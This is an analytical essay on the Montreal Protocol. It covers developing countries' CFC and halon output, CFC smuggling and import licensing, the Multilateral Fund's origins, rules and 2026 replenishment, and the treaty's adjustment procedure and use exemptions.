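CFC production in developing countries nearly doubled while consumption hardly changed. In 1986 these countries consumed about 75,000 tonnes more than they produced and imported the difference. By 1997 the gap had shrunk to about 30,000 tonnes, so much of the new output replaced CFCs that richer countries had once supplied. India went further, producing about 17,000 tonnes more than it consumed. DeSombre reports that companies from richer countries set up joint ventures in Article 5 countries to continue producing, which amounts to time-limited leakage within the treaty.

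Consumption trends also differed widely among the countries in the total. China's use of CFCs rose by 75 per cent and Indonesia's roughly seventeenfold, while Mexico's fell by more than half. According to DeSombre, Mexico and Venezuela had tried early on to follow the richer parties' schedule.

Halons are more troubling because they destroy so much ozone per tonne. In 1998 NOAA reported that China had accounted for almost 90 per cent of the world's halon production in 1994, and its share was the same in 1997, according to UNEP's figures. This production was legal because China's freeze on halons was still years away.

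These increases were much smaller than the cuts elsewhere. Between 1986 and 1997, richer parties reduced their CFC production by about 955,000 weighted tonnes, nearly eighteen times the increase in Article 5 countries. For halons, the cut was only about five times the increase. By 1997 China and India accounted for 35 per cent of the world's remaining CFC consumption, but that tonnage was equal to under 6 per cent of the 1986 world total.

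It is hard to tell how much of the growth was an attempt to raise baselines. China was industrialising rapidly, and its demand for refrigerators would have grown under any treaty. According to UNEP (2000), CFC production in Article 5 countries in 1998 was 7 per cent below its average for the baseline years of 1995–97, and halon production was 33 per cent below, even though neither freeze had begun. The drop could mean that countries had inflated their baselines and had less reason to keep output high after 1997, but countries phasing out early with the Fund's help would have produced the same pattern.

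### Did richer countries do the same before 1987?

*Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) looks for signs that producers in richer countries raised their output before the treaty because they expected it. The paper compares the United States with the "rest of the world", which in its data means mainly Europe and Japan, so it is not about developing countries.

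They treat the two as rivals who choose their output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 each year partly in response to each other. After allowing for national income and the price of oil, they estimate how much one side's output rose for each extra tonne made by the other:

| Period | US response | Response of the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–74 | 0.84 tonnes | 1.06 tonnes |
| 1975–82 | 0.61 tonnes | 1.69 tonnes |
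| 1983–87 | 0.58 tonnes | 1.78 tonnes |

Auffhammer and colleagues calculate from these changes that strategic behaviour added a net 200,000 tonnes of CFCs in the years just before the treaty, or about 1 per cent of all the CFCs the world had ever made.

The incentive the economists describe is real, but their estimate probably overstates the effect of anticipating a treaty. It measures the change from 1958–74 to 1983–87, and most of that change had already happened by 1975–82, before governments began negotiating limits. The economists attribute the earlier shift to the American ban on most CFC sprays, which left a market for foreign producers to take over. After 1982, when a treaty was in prospect, the figure for the rest of the world rose only from 1.69 to 1.78. The estimate is also shaky because the economists had just thirty years of data and no separate figures for individual countries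 outside the United States.

### Smuggling into the richer countries

From 1996 a company in Mexico or India could legally make CFC-12 that an American garage could no longer legally import, except in special cases. The gas was safe to handle and easy to hide, and DeSombre describes several ways to smuggle it. A smuggler could declare that a shipment was passing through the United States to a country where CFCs were legal, then unload it and never send it on. Another could label new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were legal to trade and almost impossible to tell from new ones. Others drove CFCs over the border from Mexico, where production was cheap, or from Canada, where taxes were low.

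Different deadlines explain the supply of chemicals to smuggle, but DeSombre thinks demand mattered more, and she traces much of it to a tax. In 1990 the United States began charging an excise tax of $1.37 per pound of CFC-11, with other chemicals taxed in proportion to their ozone-depleting potential. By 1995 the rate was $5.35, and many of the taxed chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. The tax made substitutes competitive, as intended, but it also let anyone who could avoid it profit, even before the import ban.

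Most of the demand for smuggled CFCs came from car air conditioning. About 90 per cent of American cars had an air conditioner, and converting one to a new refrigerant cost between 200 and 800 dollars. A garage with smuggled CFCs could charge less than its competitors for a refill and still make up to 2,000 dollars on a canister. Importers got "a better return on their investment than cocaine", according to an American prosecutor quoted in *HFC Smuggling* (Welch 2017).

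The gap between the deadlines for developed and developing countries was even longer for halons than for CFCs, and China was making plenty of halons, yet DeSombre found only a small black market in them, mostly outside the United States. Congress had not applied the full tax to halons. At the 1990 rate, the formula would have set the tax on halon-1301 at 13.70 dollars a pound, but the law charged nothing that year and at most 25 cents a pound for the next three. This supports her view that the tax did more than the grace period to encourage smuggling. It doesn't settle the matter, because halon users also had a good supply of cheap recycled gas and were reluctant to use chemicals of unknown origin in fire-protection systems.

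Investigators traced much of the contraband to Russia, which had no grace period and missed the deadlines it shared with richer countries.

Estimates of how much was smuggled are rough. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to drugs among smuggled goods by value. Industry sources suggested in 1995 that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use might have come from the black market, though legal producers had an interest in a high figure. Jerry Mahlman, a NOAA scientist, warned that 10 per cent cheating could stop CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling. DeSombre took the lack of decline in the two main CFCs during the 1990s as a sign that smuggling had already done damage, but that is weak evidence, because legal production continued through the decade and old refrigerators and foams were still leaking.

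She expected the trade to fade as old cars were scrapped, since new ones used other refrigerants and large industrial users avoided smuggled CFCs, which were often impure. Welch concludes that the United States largely defeated the black market, but too slowly to avoid further harm to the ozone layer.

### The licensing system of 1997

A 1997 amendment requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Parties had until January 2000, or three months after the amendment took effect for them, whichever was later. Article 5 parties could wait until 2002 to license methyl bromide and until 2005 to license HCFCs. Each party must tell the Secretariat when its licensing system is running, and the Secretariat circulates a list of the parties that have reported.

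Licences make several of the smugglers' methods harder. A customs officer can check whether a cylinder is legal by asking for the importer's licence, rather than having to work it out from the gas itself. Officials can also compare one country's export licences with another's import licences to look for shipments that left but never arrived. To counter false recycling, another rule bars a party that cannot stop making a chemical by its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it, except for destruction.

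Licensing does little to stop trucks from carrying undeclared cylinders across a border. Only 24 parties had ratified the amendment by September 1999, so the system also started with few members.

### Could the treaty have done without the delay?

Some critics called the later deadlines a loophole that the parties should close. DeSombre replies that the treaty would not have been politically possible without them, so the parties could not have avoided smuggling by setting one deadline for everybody. She also defends the excise tax, arguing that by speeding the switch to substitutes, it was likely to save far more ozone than smuggled CFCs would destroy.

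Her argument about deadlines is persuasive, although nobody can test it. Developing countries had done little to cause the problem and ranked it low among their concerns, and most of them stayed out at first even with the ten-year delay on offer. It is unlikely that more would have joined without it. Their absence would also have been damaging. According to a 1990 estimate, India and China alone would be using a third of the world's CFCs by 2008.

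Developing countries needed extra time, but not a baseline that they could still raise eight years after the treaty was signed. The parties could have kept the 2010 deadline and measured the cuts from, say, 1989 to 1991, with a minimum allowance for countries that had barely begun to use CFCs. That would have reduced the incentive to build CFC plants in the mid-1990s, though it might also have deterred China and India from joining, because they were planning to expand production.

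### Whether developing countries met the 2010 deadline

In 2000, a year after the freeze began, DeSombre considered it an open question whether developing countries would stop using CFCs and how much that would cost. Their larger industries had given them more bargaining power. Malaysia had already indicated that it would have to delay its phase-out without more money. India Environment Portal's *Ten years of the Protocol* reported that, in the same period, some Article 5 countries were ahead of schedule while consumption was still rising in others.

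The evidence suggests that developing countries, as a group, met the deadline. China, which had made almost half of the developing world's CFCs in 1997, announced that it had ended their manufacture and import in July 2007, two and a half years early, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. Reporting also improved. UNEP's comparison of CFC consumption in 1986, 1996 and 1997 had complete figures for only 103 of 127 Article 5 parties. UNEP recorded that by 2010 every party had submitted all the annual data it owed for the years up to 2008.

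Those figures come from governments, which could misreport them, but atmospheric measurements provide a partial check. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that scientists monitoring the atmosphere had grown used to seeing CFC concentrations fall at a steady or increasing rate. That would have been unlikely if several large countries had secretly carried on at their old levels. The same monitoring later exposed a serious breach, a rise in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China after 2012.

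## China, India and the Multilateral Fund

China and India were the most important countries outside the treaty at the end of the 1980s. Both made their own CFCs and expected to use far more, and neither joined until richer countries had agreed to help pay for the switch to substitutes. The Multilateral Fund, created by that agreement in 1990, has since approved more than four billion dollars for projects in developing countries.

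### Why the two stayed out

In 1987 negotiators accepted that developing countries would need money and technology to comply, but they did not decide who would provide them or how much. When the parties met in London in June 1990, the only large CFC users in the developing world that had joined the protocol were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela, according to DeSombre.

The ban on trade with nonparties put pressure on importers, as she notes, but it did not stop nonparties from trading with one another. If China and India had stayed out of the treaty and sold CFCs to other nonparties, a second trading bloc could have formed, and importers could have stayed out too.

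China and India produced too little in the late 1980s to supply such a bloc, but the growth in their output over the next decade shows that the threat was credible.

Joining also looked expensive. DeSombre reports that many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Western and Japanese companies owned much of the technology for making them. The ten-year grace period postponed these costs but did not reduce them.

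### The bargain in London

China and India both wanted richer countries to pay for the switch and make the new technology available. India in particular wanted developing countries' obligations to depend on receiving both the money and the technology. The United States at first opposed any fund because it feared developing countries would then expect the same in every later environmental treaty. It dropped its opposition shortly before the London meeting, and the parties wrote into the treaty that the Fund was without prejudice to arrangements on other environmental issues.

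China and India got four things:

- **Money.** The parties set up an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could rise by up to $80 million if more countries joined. Delegates understood the extra money to be for China and India.
- **Technology.** Parties promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes quickly and on fair terms. Governments could not promise more than that, since private companies held most of the patents.
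- **A link between the two sides' duties.** Under Article 5 as amended in London, developing countries' capacity to comply, and their carrying out of the controls, "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and technology transfer.
- **Votes.** Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that runs the Fund.

The link between duties is weaker than it looks, because a developing country cannot release itself from its own duties. If it thinks the help has fallen short, it notifies the Secretariat, and a meeting of all the parties decides what to do. The country is safe from the non-compliance procedure in the meantime, but its deadlines stay in the treaty. The London text already had a clause linking the duties, although DeSombre describes such clauses as a step that later treaties took beyond the Protocol, and quotes a similar one from the 1992 Convention on Biological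 Diversity.

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and each accepted the London Amendment on joining. The full $240 million became the Fund's starting capital. The extra $80 million came to about four cents for each person in the two countries, so the sum itself can hardly have persuaded them. Richer parties had also promised to meet agreed costs for as long as the controls required, and that promise was worth more.

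The order of events suggests that the Fund was decisive, and DeSombre credits it with making universal membership possible. But the trade ban was also tightening in those two years, so the dates alone cannot separate the Fund's effect from the ban's.

### What the Fund pays for

The parties have agreed on an indicative list of incremental costs, which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) summarises in its latest study of the Fund's needs. For manufacturers, the list includes converting factories or building new ones, buying patents and designs, paying royalties, training staff, retiring equipment early and importing substitutes. For users of the chemicals, it includes replacing equipment early and recycling or destroying old stocks. The Fund also pays for work that does not directly reduce production or use of the chemicals, such as running the government offices that issue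 import licences.

Take an invented refrigerator factory that uses 25 tonnes of CFC a year and would have to spend $500,000 on a new production line:

- $100,000 of the cost is for making the line bigger, which the treaty doesn't require. The incremental cost is therefore $400,000.
- A foreign company owns a quarter of the factory. The Fund does not pay for foreign-owned shares, so the eligible cost falls to $300,000.
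- Dividing $300,000 by 25,000 kilograms gives $12 for each kilogram of yearly use. The Fund sets thresholds of this kind for different industries, so if the threshold here were $10, the grant would fall to $250,000.

The owners end up roughly where they would have been without the treaty, apart from any costs the Fund refuses to cover. In principle, they do not profit from the conversion. But a new production line is often better than the old one, so somebody has to judge how much of its price is for improvements that the owners should pay for themselves.

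Only richer parties have to contribute to the Fund. They divide the total according to the United Nations budget scale, adjusted so that no party pays more than 22 per cent. They can pay in cash, with promissory notes, or partly through projects run directly with a developing country. Much of the money returns to the contributing countries, whose companies sell the equipment, chemicals and expertise. DeSombre counts this among the reasons the main chemical producers were willing to work within the treaty.

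### Who decides

All the parties set the size of the Fund every three years. An Executive Committee then decides how to spend the money. Its fourteen seats, seven for richer parties and seven for Article 5 parties, rotate among countries.

The Committee tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of all the votes and a majority within each group, which means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Under a simple two-thirds rule, the seven richer members could have passed a proposal with the support of only three developing countries, and the developing countries could have spent the money with the support of only three contributors. Requiring a majority within each group prevents both. Votes were unlikely in practice, but DeSombre thinks the rule helped convince each group that the other could not take control.

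Projects reach the Committee through implementing agencies, mainly the World Bank, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). These agencies have an interest in getting their projects approved, so the Fund needed someone else to check them. At its third meeting, in 1991, the Committee rejected all the work programmes the agencies had submitted, calling them confusing and overlapping. The rejection shocked the agencies, and they began to coordinate their plans.

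The Committee also gradually gave more of the checking to the Fund's secretariat, which is independent of the agencies. Its staff comment on each proposal before the Committee meets and send weak ones back for revision. The agencies and a subcommittee review projects too, but according to DeSombre most people involved regarded the secretariat's review as the most important. This review also revealed general problems, because a doubtful item in one project often raised a policy question for all of them.

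### Paying for plants that should not have been built

At first, the Fund added to the incentive to expand CFC production during the grace period, because a company could build a plant, sell CFCs for several years and then collect a grant to switch to something else.

DeSombre reports that the Committee responded by refusing to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995. She says it also decided that no Article 5 party would be allowed to build new plants after December 1995. It is hard to see how the Committee could have enforced this ban, because the treaty still let these countries expand production. The refusal to pay was easier to apply, since the Committee controlled the money.

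The cut-off did not cover old plants. In 1996, China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others to increase its halon output. If the Fund had agreed, it would have paid for a cut at one plant while China's total output rose.

The existing rules allowed the application, though DeSombre calls it contrary to their spirit. The Committee eventually disallowed such funding. A country seeking money to close or convert a production plant then had to show that its overall consumption of the chemical was falling.

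The Fund now usually signs an agreement with a country that covers several years and limits national use, instead of paying factory by factory. The country and the Committee first agree on a starting figure for the consumption that remains to be cut, and each project reduces it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that once a country has an agreement to phase out HCFCs completely, it has no consumption left for which it can claim funding. In these HCFC agreements, the Committee also asks the agencies to leave a tenth of the money for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners until the last year, so that a country still has funding to lose if it falls behind near the end.

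These changes made it much harder to be paid for a cut that did not happen. But they relied on figures that governments supplied, so the Fund also pays for checks on countries' reported consumption.

### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is the tendency to behave less carefully when somebody else will bear the cost. DeSombre raises it as an objection to the Fund as a whole. If developing countries can persuade others to pay for environmental action, they may put off measures they would otherwise have taken themselves.

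The Chinese halon application is the clearest example, but the problem can arise without any attempt to exploit the rules. A refrigerator maker in a developing country may see that its export markets are turning against CFCs and plan to convert at its own expense. Once a grant is possible, the company has a reason to wait. The Fund then pays for a conversion that would have happened anyway, and the factory uses CFCs for another year or two. A cut-off for new plants does not prevent this, and the Fund's reviewers would struggle to detect it because they would have to know what the company would have done without a grant.

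Waiting can also strengthen a government's bargaining position. Before the 1999 meeting of the parties, when the Fund was due for new money, developing countries pressed for a larger amount. DeSombre feared that they would keep demanding more money in return for their cooperation.

She was also concerned about the precedent, which had worried the United States in 1990. She writes that every major global environmental agreement negotiated since the Protocol had included aid for developing countries' incremental costs. The sums for ozone were modest, but applying the same principle to climate change would cost far more and could make a deal harder to reach.

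Moral hazard, the first part of the objection, does harm only if the countries would have acted without the money, and there is little sign that China or India would have done so by the treaty's deadlines. They were planning to expand, they had the raw materials and the market, and they had already turned down a version of the treaty that offered ten extra years but no fund. Richer countries had also caused most of the damage, so it is fair that they pay. DeSombre accepts this as a possible defence of the precedent.

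The Fund probably slowed some companies that would have converted early, and it certainly gave China an opportunity that its government tried to use. But the alternative was to leave the two countries outside the treaty, with no limit on their production at any date. The Fund was better than that, especially after the Committee tightened its rules.

The reply doesn't remove the worry about precedent. The Fund was affordable because relatively few factories made or used the chemicals, and most could switch for a few dollars per kilogram. A government that concludes from the Fund that paying for membership works in general would be ignoring how little the switch cost.

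### What the money has bought

By early 1999 richer parties had contributed more than $847 million, and the Committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The projects were expected to end the consumption of more than 119,000 weighted tonnes, and about a third of that consumption had already ended, according to DeSombre. For comparison, Article 5 parties consumed about 140,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997. Dividing the contributions by the expected cut gives a one-time payment of roughly $7 for each kilogram of yearly consumption. The United States was then collecting a tax of more than $11 on every kilogram of CFC-11 sold.

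The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that by December 2025 the Fund's total had reached $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and that 87 per cent of the projects were complete. The total averages about $125 million a year since 1991. With CFCs and halons phased out, the Fund now pays to phase out HCFCs and cut HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone.

The parties have topped up the Fund twelve times since its initial capital, most recently in Kigali in November 2026:

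| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, plus interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 1994–96 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–99 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–02 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
| 2003–05 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–08 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–11 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–14 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–17 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–20 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
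| 2021–23 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–26 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–29 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The figures for 2027–29 come from the Ozone Secretariat and the rest from the panel. The new contributions are almost a third lower than in 2024–26 and, even before allowing for inflation, the smallest since the Fund's first three years. Nearly half of the total is money left over from earlier periods.

### The dispute over the 2026 replenishment

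In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. This consisted of $451 million to $573 million for HCFCs, $702 million to $1.053 billion for HFCs, and $129 million for government ozone offices and running the Fund. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that by November the panel had lowered the range slightly, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, which is between 41 and 57 per cent of the November estimate.

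Part of the range comes from the timing of the Fund's payments rather than their total. The panel offered two schedules for HFC spending. Under its lower cost assumptions, both total about $2.3 billion over nine years, but the faster one spends $970 million in 2027–29 and the slower one $702 million. The slower schedule therefore defers about $270 million until after 2029. Timing cannot explain the whole gap, because even the bottom of the panel's range is far above $695 million.

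The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) describes the case contributors made at preparatory talks in Bangkok in July. Australia and the United States said that the last replenishment had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates had left a large amount of money unspent. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to start from the amounts of the chemicals countries actually used, not the maximum the treaty allowed.

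That last point is strong. The panel had measured the required HFC cuts from countries' baselines, as instructed, although some countries were already using less. It had also assumed that the 19 developing countries still outside the HFC controls would all join by 2029, which it admitted to Japan was optimistic. Past spending gives contributors some further support. New contributions agreed for 1991 to 2026 total about $5.2 billion, some $800 million more than the spending the Committee had approved by the end of 2025, though another year of spending remained and some contributors had probably not paid in full. The Fund's HFC work had also begun cheaply. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) puts the cost of first-stage plans in 91 countries at $174.5 million.

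Developing countries replied that their needs were growing. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon asked for a replenishment in line with the panel's findings. Cuba said that a country using very little refrigerant must still write regulations, train technicians and run a licensing system, so its cost per kilogram is high. The Cook Islands and Samoa made a similar point about the Pacific. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the estimate to cover all compliance costs, including the disposal of old refrigerants. China, the developing world's largest consumer of HCFCs, opposed any special calculation method for individual countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

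In its estimate, the panel also left out the cost of the offices that manage projects within each country, and it took 15 per cent off the grants to manufacturers to allow for foreign ownership. Reversing both choices would raise the estimate by around 15 per cent. In Kigali, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked for an ambitious and predictable replenishment, saying that everything else depended on it, allAfrica reports.

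Unspent money is weaker evidence than contributors suggested, because it can mean either that the work costs less than expected or that it is late. The carry-over in 2024–26 was unusually large partly because the parties had decided to hold back $246 million due in 2018–20 until after 2023. First-stage HFC plans are cheap because they cover only the first small cuts, and the panel expects the next stage to cost much more. Still, money that a fund cannot spend within three years is of little use, and a country whose use is already below its limit does not need a grant to meet it.

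The parties settled on $695 million in the early hours of Saturday 7 November. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate and says that the package also deals with the efficient use of unspent funds. But many delegates said that the amount did not reflect their real and growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The next test is in January 2030, by which time developing countries must cut HCFCs to 2.5 per cent of their baseline. A country that misses the target could cite the London wording and blame the shortage of money, and contributors would no doubt ask how much was still in the Fund.

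## Faster cuts and exemptions without ratification: CFCs and methyl bromide

The parties set the 2030 deadline for HCFCs in 2007 through an adjustment, which no state had to ratify. Earlier adjustments had turned the original promise to halve CFC use into a ban. The parties can also exempt particular uses from a ban without ratification. After 2005 they exempted thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide a year, much of it for farmers in the United States.

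### How an adjustment works

Besides changing the cuts for controlled substances, adjustments under Article 2(9) of the Protocol can correct the figures for how much damage each chemical does. The current text, published as *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, sets out the procedure:

- Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the cost and availability of substitutes.
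- The Secretariat sends any proposal to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
- The parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails they may vote "as a last resort", and the proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, plus a second kind of majority.
- The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party. Six months later the change binds them all, including any that voted against it.

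The first adjustment shows the usual pace. The lawyer Anne Gallagher writes in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992) that a working group met four times between August 1989 and June 1990 and drafted new cuts with the help of the panels' reports. The Secretariat circulated the drafts in December 1989, and the parties adopted the cuts in London the following June. They took effect on 7 March 1991.

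### The voting rules of 1987 and 1990

In 1987 the second majority required the parties voting in favour to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of controlled substances, so the largest users could block a proposal if they acted together. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this requirement with separate majorities among Article 5 parties and among richer parties.

In a hypothetical meeting, 110 Article 5 parties and 40 richer parties all vote. The three largest users, which account for 55 per cent of consumption, vote no, and everyone else votes yes. Under the 1987 rule the proposal fails despite a vote of 147 to 3, because the yes votes represent only 45 per cent of consumption. Under the 1990 rule it passes. If instead all 110 Article 5 parties but only 15 richer ones vote yes, the proposal has 125 votes, well over two-thirds, but fails under the 1990 rule because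 15 is not a majority of 40.

The change took power from the biggest users and gave each group a veto. DeSombre notes that the parties could then act more easily without the consent of some important states.

The new veto mattered to developing countries mainly at the start. In the example, a proposal needs 100 votes and richer parties can supply at most 40, so at least 60 of the 110 Article 5 parties must support it, which is already a majority of them. The separate majority adds protection only while Article 5 parties make up less than two-thirds of the membership, as they did in 1990, when few had joined.

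The new voting rule was an amendment, so it applied only to states that ratified it. It came into force in August 1992, when many parties had still not ratified it. If the parties had held a contested vote at the Copenhagen meeting that November, they would have faced the awkward question of which rule to use.

### Adjustments, amendments and decisions

| | Adjustment | Amendment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
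| Purpose | Change the cuts for listed chemicals | Add chemicals or change the treaty's rules | Grant exemptions, settle details and run the treaty |
| Adoption | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in each group | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails, then ratification | Usually consensus |
| Who is bound | Every party | Parties that ratify | No ratification needed, but the legal force is disputed |
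| Start | Six months after notice | When enough states have ratified | When the meeting adopts it, or on a date it sets |

The London meeting adopted an adjustment and an amendment together, so it is a good place to compare their speed. The adjustment bound every party after about eight months. The amendment took more than two years to come into force, on 10 August 1992, and it bound only the states that had ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) counts 65 such states by the end of July 1993.

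The London Amendment could easily have taken longer to take effect. The Vienna Convention normally requires two-thirds of a protocol's parties to ratify an amendment first, but the parties lowered the threshold to twenty, as Gallagher explains. Ratification is still slow. By November 2026, 176 of 198 parties had ratified the 2016 amendment on HFCs, according to allAfrica.

Adjustments are faster, but they apply only to chemicals already on the lists. During the talks before London, negotiators learned that the 1987 treaty did not cover "designer substances", close chemical relatives of the five listed CFCs that companies could legally have switched to. The lists also omitted the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Adding all of these required an amendment. The parties could then adjust their deadlines, and in 1992 they moved the end date for the additional CFCs from 2000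 to 1996.

Gallagher reads a sentence in the 1987 text as allowing the parties to add chemicals by a two-thirds vote alone. In 1990 the parties weakened the largest users' control over adjustments, but they also deleted that sentence through the London Amendment. On her reading, they gave up the chance to bind an unwilling state to restrictions on new chemicals.

### From half to zero

The original cuts soon looked too small. At their first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, the parties heard that chlorine and bromine would keep building up even if every country joined and complied, and would eventually settle at levels too high for the ozone layer to recover. More than eighty governments, including some outside the treaty, agreed in principle to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

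The parties then adjusted the CFC limits for richer countries twice in three years. The table gives the consumption allowed in selected years as a percentage of the 1986 level:

| Year | Agreed in 1987 | Adjusted in London, 1990 | Adjusted in Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
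| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For a short time, the London schedule was looser than the one it replaced, because it dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993. It was much tighter overall. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have used the following amounts from 1994 to 2000:

- 1987 terms: 4.5 years × 80 tonnes + 2.5 years × 50 tonnes = 485 tonnes;
- London terms: 100 tonnes + 2 years × 50 tonnes + 3 years × 15 tonnes = 245 tonnes;
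- Copenhagen terms: 2 years × 25 tonnes = 50 tonnes.

The two adjustments therefore removed about nine-tenths of what the original treaty would have allowed in those seven years, apart from exempted uses. They also turned the original freeze on halons into a ban.

These figures overstate how much the adjustments deepened the cuts, because some governments had already decided to go further than the treaty. Thirteen countries, including Canada, West Germany and Australia, declared in London that they would stop using CFCs by 1997. The European Community and the United States were also tightening their own laws. Adjustments still mattered to these governments because they held competitors to the same deadline. The entire extra cut was new for parties that had no such plans.

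The parties have adjusted the treaty at seven meetings so far, most recently in Quito in 2018. The 2007 adjustment, which sped up the cuts to HCFCs, asked a lot of developing countries. With it, the parties had used every available form of rule on HCFCs. In 1990 they had adopted a non-binding resolution to phase out the chemicals by 2040, or by 2020 if possible, and in 1992 they had brought them under control by amendment.

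Before 2007, Article 5 parties had only a freeze in 2016 and a final deadline of 2040. The 2007 adjustment brought the freeze forward to 2013 and required cuts of 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020, 67.5 per cent by 2025 and 97.5 per cent by 2030. The small remainder, for servicing existing equipment, may continue until 2040. Richer parties had to cut their use by 75 per cent by 2010, up from 65 per cent. Developing countries accepted the adjustment together with a promise of sufficient money from the Multilateral Fund, a bargain much like the one in London.

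### Why governments accepted being bound in advance

Gallagher points out that adjustments depart from what lawyers commonly describe as a rule of international law, that a treaty can be revised only if all its parties consent. The Protocol also forbids reservations, which let a state exempt itself from part of a treaty, so a government that loses a vote on an adjustment cannot opt out of just that change.

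The United States had objected to a similar clause a few years earlier. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, changes to the rules for mining the seabed could bind all members a year after three-quarters had ratified them. President Reagan called such provisions "clearly incompatible with the United States process on treaties", because they bypassed the Senate. The Montreal Protocol's clause requires no ratifications at all, yet the Senate approved the treaty in 1988. Gallagher found little sign that negotiators had paid the clause any attention.

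If so, governments may not have weighed the clause carefully, but there are good reasons why they could tolerate it. The clause is narrow. An adjustment changes only the numbers for a chemical that a state has already agreed to control, whereas a seabed amendment could have rewritten a whole system of mining. At most, an adjustment can turn a partial cut into a complete one, and the treaty's preamble already gave elimination as the ultimate aim. In 1987 the consumption test also protected the largest users.

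The parties also prefer to keep negotiating rather than outvote a member. They did not outvote China over Taiwan in 1992, and they called an extra meeting when they reached deadlock over methyl bromide in 2003. Neither dispute was about an adjustment, but a government with serious objections to one could reasonably expect similar treatment. A lone objector still has less bargaining power when it knows the others could vote to proceed without it.

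The last safeguard is the right to withdraw. A party may give a year's notice once four years have passed since it took on the CFC freeze. Read literally, this meant that an Article 5 party, whose freeze began in July 1999, could not give notice before July 2003. The Copenhagen adjustment took effect in September 1993 but did not end CFC use until January 1996, so a richer party had enough time to withdraw first. No state has left, and any that did would have faced the ban on trade with nonparties.

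DeSombre is astonished that so little had been written about adjustments by 2000. Adjustments made deeper cuts possible without losing members that were slow to ratify. But they depended on those members having already joined and finding it unattractive to leave, so they explain the depth of the cuts better than the treaty's wide membership.

### Essential uses

A complete ban is harder to accept than a 50 per cent cut, because it prohibits even the few uses that have no substitute. The parties therefore allowed themselves to exempt uses they agree are essential.

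The parties set the conditions for exemptions in Copenhagen. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Even then, a country may make or import more of the chemical only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the need for it and cannot get enough from existing stocks. Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine, became the best-known exempted use.

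A government has to apply for an exemption at least nine months before the meeting that will decide on it, or six months for halons. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel then reports on the request, including how much is needed and for how long. DeSombre says a number of applications failed and the parties upheld the refusals.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill fungi, insects, worms and weeds. They cover the ground with plastic sheets, but EPA's *Methyl Bromide* estimates that 50 to 95 per cent of the gas enters the atmosphere. The parties added methyl bromide to the treaty by amendment in 1992. In 1997 they used an adjustment to set 2005 as the end date for richer countries, and exempted "critical uses" in the same paragraph.

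The test for a critical use is looser than the one for an essential use. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the government requesting the exemption must find that going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption", and that the user has no feasible and acceptable alternative. Losing a strawberry crop could meet the market disruption condition, even though the crop could hardly count as critical for the functioning of society. The requesting government makes these findings itself, but the parties decide how much methyl bromide to allow.

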